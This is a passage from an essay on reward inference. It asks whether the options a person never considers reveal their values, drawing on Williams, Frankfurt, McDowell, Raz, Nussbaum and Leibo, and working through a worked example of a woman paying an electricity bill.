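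The experiments support step 2 well, but step 3 follows only if whatever keeps an option out of mind has nothing to do with the person's values. For instance, subtracting a multiple of $\log q$ from the inferred values removes everything that entered through $q$, some of which may reflect what the person values.

### Actions that should never come up

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*, the British moral philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man discussing how to deal with business rivals. The man says that of course they could have the rivals killed, but that they should set this aside from the start. We feel uneasy about him because the idea should never have come up. Williams's explanation is that people need to be able to rely on certain things, such as not being killed, used or lied to, and the best way to secure this is often for others not to think of such actions at all. He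 calls this "deliberative silence".

If Williams is right, someone who never thinks of murder differs in character from someone who considers it and decides against it. Step 1 misses this difference because both would make the same choice from a full list. Williams made a related point in a 1976 essay about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he stops to check that morality permits him to favour her, he has "one thought too many". The extra thought is a justification, not an option, but here too, stopping to think shows that something is missing.

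Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, applies the idea to rationality. Suppose someone calmly weighs whether to destroy the world to avoid a scratched finger, and decides against it. The decision is right, but Frankfurt argues that having to deliberate about it shows that something is wrong with the person. He calls such choices unthinkable, though a person can still imagine them. Zimmerman (1995), in *Responsibility Regarding the Unthinkable*, describes Connie, who sees other pedestrians walk past a bleeding child and rushes to help. She can imagine ignoring the child but can't seriously consider doing it.

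McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes courage in a similar way. When a courageous person faces a danger they ought to face, the danger gives them no reason to run, because their duty has "silenced" it rather than outweighed it. Someone who feels the pull to run and overcomes it behaves the same way, but McDowell, following Aristotle, calls this self-control rather than virtue.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz wrote about *exclusionary reasons*, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) sets out an account on which a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives you a reason to go and a reason not to be guided by some of the considerations against going. The promise can still be defeated, for example if an elderly relative urgently needs help. Some critics took Raz to mean that people shouldn't even think about the excluded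 considerations, but Raz denies this, according to Hatzistavrou (2012) in *Motivation, Reconsideration and Exclusionary Reasons*. Hatzistavrou adds that a sound decision gives a person reason not to reopen the question. Someone who has settled on a holiday in Santorini can daydream about the beaches of Chalkidiki, as long as they don't seriously start choosing again. A learner that saw them book Santorini without comparing the two might wrongly infer that they had overlooked Chalkidiki, when they were keeping to a decision they had already made.

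Only Williams discusses actions that never come to mind. Frankfurt, McDowell and Raz accept that a person may think of an action, but deny that the thought has to count in the decision.

Many philosophers doubt that silencing happens. In *The price of virtue*, Baxley argues that acting well can mean giving up something of value, and that a wise person recognises the loss. Vigani (2019), in *Virtuous Construal*, defends McDowell but concedes that showing silencing is psychologically plausible doesn't establish that it occurs. Reward inference needs only the weaker claim that people's values have some influence on which options they think of. People more inclined to take risks also think of more risky options, which fits this claim, though the finding concerns risk and not morality.

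### An unpaid bill and two learners

Suppose Rosa is short of money for her electricity bill on ten occasions, and each time she borrows from her sister. She never considers stealing the money, or applying to the supplier's hardship fund, which she has never heard of but would gladly use.

Two learners watch Rosa. Each starts at even odds on whether she finds theft acceptable, and at even odds for the fund. Each assumes that when people consider an alternative, they take it half the time if they find it acceptable and 2% of the time if they don't. The first learner treats everything Rosa didn't do as something she considered and rejected. The second knows that neither alternative came to mind and treats this as inattention, so it learns nothing about whether she finds them acceptable.

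| How the learner treats the absence | Confidence that Rosa objects to theft | Confidence that she objects to the fund |
|---|---|---|
| As rejection | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| As inattention | 50% | 50% |
| As evidence that depends on the option | 89% | 50% |

The first learner is right about theft, but it also won't suggest the fund, a cheaper tariff or any other harmless option Rosa hasn't thought of. The second can suggest the fund, but it ignores the evidence in her behaviour that theft is different. If it has to get the bill paid as cheaply as possible, nothing it has learned from her would rule out stealing.

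The last row shows a learner that lets $q$ depend on the person's values for some options but not others. It assumes that someone who finds theft acceptable would think of it on 20% of such occasions, and someone who objects to it on 1%. Ten occasions without the thought then multiply the odds that the person objects by about eight. The learner also assumes that people who would like the fund are as unlikely to think of it as people who wouldn't, so not thinking of it is no evidence of whether the person would like it.

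Those percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The calculation also treats each occasion as independent evidence. If the same thoughts occur to Rosa every time, the learner gets no more evidence from ten occasions than from one, and its confidence about theft rises only to 55%.

Starting at even odds also puts the second learner at an unfair disadvantage. Laws, books and ordinary conversation show that most people object to theft, so a learner given this information loses little by ignoring Rosa's silence. It loses more where people differ, as they do about reading a partner's messages, which some people would never think of doing and others do without much guilt. In such cases, the options that don't occur to a person may be some of the best available evidence of their convictions.

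Even a learner that correctly infers Rosa's objection to theft may wrongly record it as a penalty to weigh against other harms. Suppose it scores theft at −10 and a missed bill at −2, so it prefers missing the bill. If Rosa would lose her home by missing the bill, and the learner scores that at −15, it will prefer theft. Someone who finds theft unthinkable doesn't make this kind of tradeoff.

Vigani discusses a similar case, which the philosopher Jeffrey Seidman raised as an objection to McDowell. A shopkeeper can avoid bankruptcy only by acting dishonestly. Seidman asks why the shopkeeper has worked so hard to save the shop if losing it is no real loss to him. Vigani replies that he can mourn the shop even though its loss gives him no reason to cheat. A learner that treated every choice as a trade-off might infer from his honesty that he cared little about the shop.

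Keeping theft off an assistant's list of options would be safer than penalizing it heavily. But a rule without exceptions can also fail, for example by leaving a child trapped in a stranger's car. Williams describes the priority of such considerations as only "virtually absolute".

### Thoughts as a record of past rewards

For everyday options, there is a simpler reason to treat what comes to mind as evidence of values: a cook who thinks of steak has probably enjoyed it before. A learner that has observed many choices and has an accurate $q$ can manage without this evidence, but one that has observed only a few choices would waste it by using first thoughts only to calculate a correction.

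However, a cached value records what used to be rewarding. Someone who gave up smoking last year may think of a cigarette after every meal and be glad not to have one. Cached values also explain why some options come to mind better than they explain why others don't. A dish the cook has never tasted has no cached value, and in the months task people were no less likely to think of the months that had lost them the most points. Rosa has never stolen anything, so past rewards and punishments for stealing can't explain why she doesn't think of it, and her upbringing is a more likely cause.

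People are also rewarded only by options they were free to try. If custom or poverty kept an option out of reach, their not thinking of it may reflect their circumstances more than what they want.

### Options that custom removes

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. She describes Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti found the abuse painful and bad, but she thought women had to put up with it and, as Nussbaum tells it, did not see it as a violation of her rights. She eventually left and now helps other women report abuse to the police.

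A learner that observed the early years and assumed that Vasanti had considered going to the police would infer that she preferred not to go. A learner that treated not considering an option as an expression of character would reach the same conclusion, but by her own later judgement both would be wrong.

The philosopher Jon Elster described a different problem, adaptive preference formation. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. If we go by the fox's preferences, keeping the grapes from it does no harm, yet it dislikes them only because it can't have them. The economist Amartya Sen and others have written about such cases, and LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes them as a common reason for refusing to measure well-being by happiness.

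Vasanti disliked the abuse all along but lacked the idea that she was entitled to have it stop. The fox sees the grapes and rejects them. Showing people more options could help someone in Vasanti's position but not the fox, whose choice would still reflect its confinement even if it considered every option. Step 1 of the argument therefore fails for the fox.

A learner can't discount every preference that adapted to circumstances, because many do. A runner who ruins a knee and comes to love swimming has adapted too, and an assistant that kept entering them for races wouldn't be helping. The important difference seems to be whether the person is content with the change. Zimmerman compares Connie with an extreme agoraphobe on this point. Neither can bring themselves to do a certain thing, but Connie wholeheartedly welcomes her inability, while the agoraphobe typically doesn't. By this standard,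 failing to consider an option expresses a person's values if, once they noticed the failure, they would want to stay that way.

This is a good standard for Connie and Rosa. It is less reliable for someone like Vasanti, who might have endorsed her own acceptance in the early years, because endorsement can adapt too.

### Whether there is a separate value to recover

All of this assumes that behaviour comes from values. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) models people without a built-in reward function. In this model, a person takes in a situation, recalls relevant memories, predicts what somebody like them would do, and then does it. They make this prediction much as a language model predicts the next words of a text.

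In one example, Alice sees an apple and a banana, remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she doesn't eat the plate, although none of her memories gives her a reason not to. Her general knowledge of what plates are for makes her very unlikely to consider eating it.

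On this account, Rosa passes over theft roughly as Alice passes over the plate, without having rejected it or made a mistake. Leibo and colleagues think that listing options, working out their consequences and choosing the best is a procedure people learn, and use when a situation seems to call for it. If they are right, a learner that tries to infer a consideration set behind every action will often be trying to infer one that didn't exist.

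Leibo and colleagues argue that their theory can explain the same facts as reward-based theories and is simpler. Its simplicity is debatable, because the model begins with a network that has absorbed a whole culture, and Alice's memory that she likes apples looks a lot like a preference written in words. If the two kinds of theory do explain the same behaviour, then behaviour can't show that people lack a reward function, just as Armstrong and Mindermann couldn't tell from behaviour which reward function people have. In an earlier, longer version, *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues say that they don't claim to describe how people "really are" and that a theory can be judged only by its usefulness.

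By that measure, a learner designed to help Rosa still has to predict whether she would be pleased to hear of the hardship fund. The theory does not assume a fixed score inside her head, but the learner's task is much the same whether her reaction comes from a stored reward or a completed pattern.

The 2024 paper also suggests a way to do part of that job without inferring anything from Rosa. A cleaning robot needs to know that it can throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that nobody has to write this into a reward function now, because a language model can be told to behave as a human janitor would. An assistant told to act like a good bookkeeper would probably leave out theft and mention the fund. The weakness is that the assistant would also copy the customs of the role. One that imitated a conventional adviser might have told Vasanti to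 stay, and Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can stabilise bad behaviour.

### Telling a conviction from an oversight

The most direct test is to mention the option. Vigani imagines a man who drops a hundred-dollar bill without noticing. One woman behind him sees a chance to help, and another sees a chance to make some money. Vigani suggests that if you proposed one woman's idea to the other, she would probably reply, "Why in the world would I do that?" Rosa would say something similar about theft, but if you mentioned the fund, she would ask how to apply.

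If she takes up the option and still likes it later, she had very probably overlooked it. A refusal is harder to interpret, because the fox also refuses, as does someone who is tempted but controls themselves or is ashamed to say yes. The test can also do harm. An assistant that listed crimes to learn Rosa's opinion of them would resemble the man who mentions killing his rivals, and it might make her a little more likely to consider theft. It would do better to ask about harmless options and rely on general knowledge for the rest.

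A learner could also compare hurried answers with considered ones. If somebody dismisses an option at once but accepts it after a minute's thought, they were probably relying on a shortcut. If they dismiss it both times, they are more likely to have a conviction against it. But hurried answers about what is possible are hard to interpret, and the considered answer isn't always the better guide to what a person values. Frankfurt describes people who conclude that they ought to do something and then find that they can't go through with it. A learner that relied on their considered answer would infer their values from their judgement rather than their will, and Frankfurt would probably say that it had missed what they care about most.

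Asking people for their reasons can distinguish "I didn't know about it" from "I don't take things that aren't mine". It can also show what they value. Someone who turns down a better invitation because they promised to have lunch with a friend may care about keeping their word but not much about the lunch. However, people often can't explain the norms they follow. Zimmerman finds torturing his cat unthinkable but isn't entirely sure why, though he suspects that fondness and disgust matter more than morality. A learner that required a good reason would discard a value he plainly holds.

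People can also fluently give reasons they have taken from custom. In the early years Vasanti could have explained why she stayed, and a learner that asked her once would have recorded her explanation as her considered view. It would have found out that she no longer accepted that explanation only by asking again after she left.
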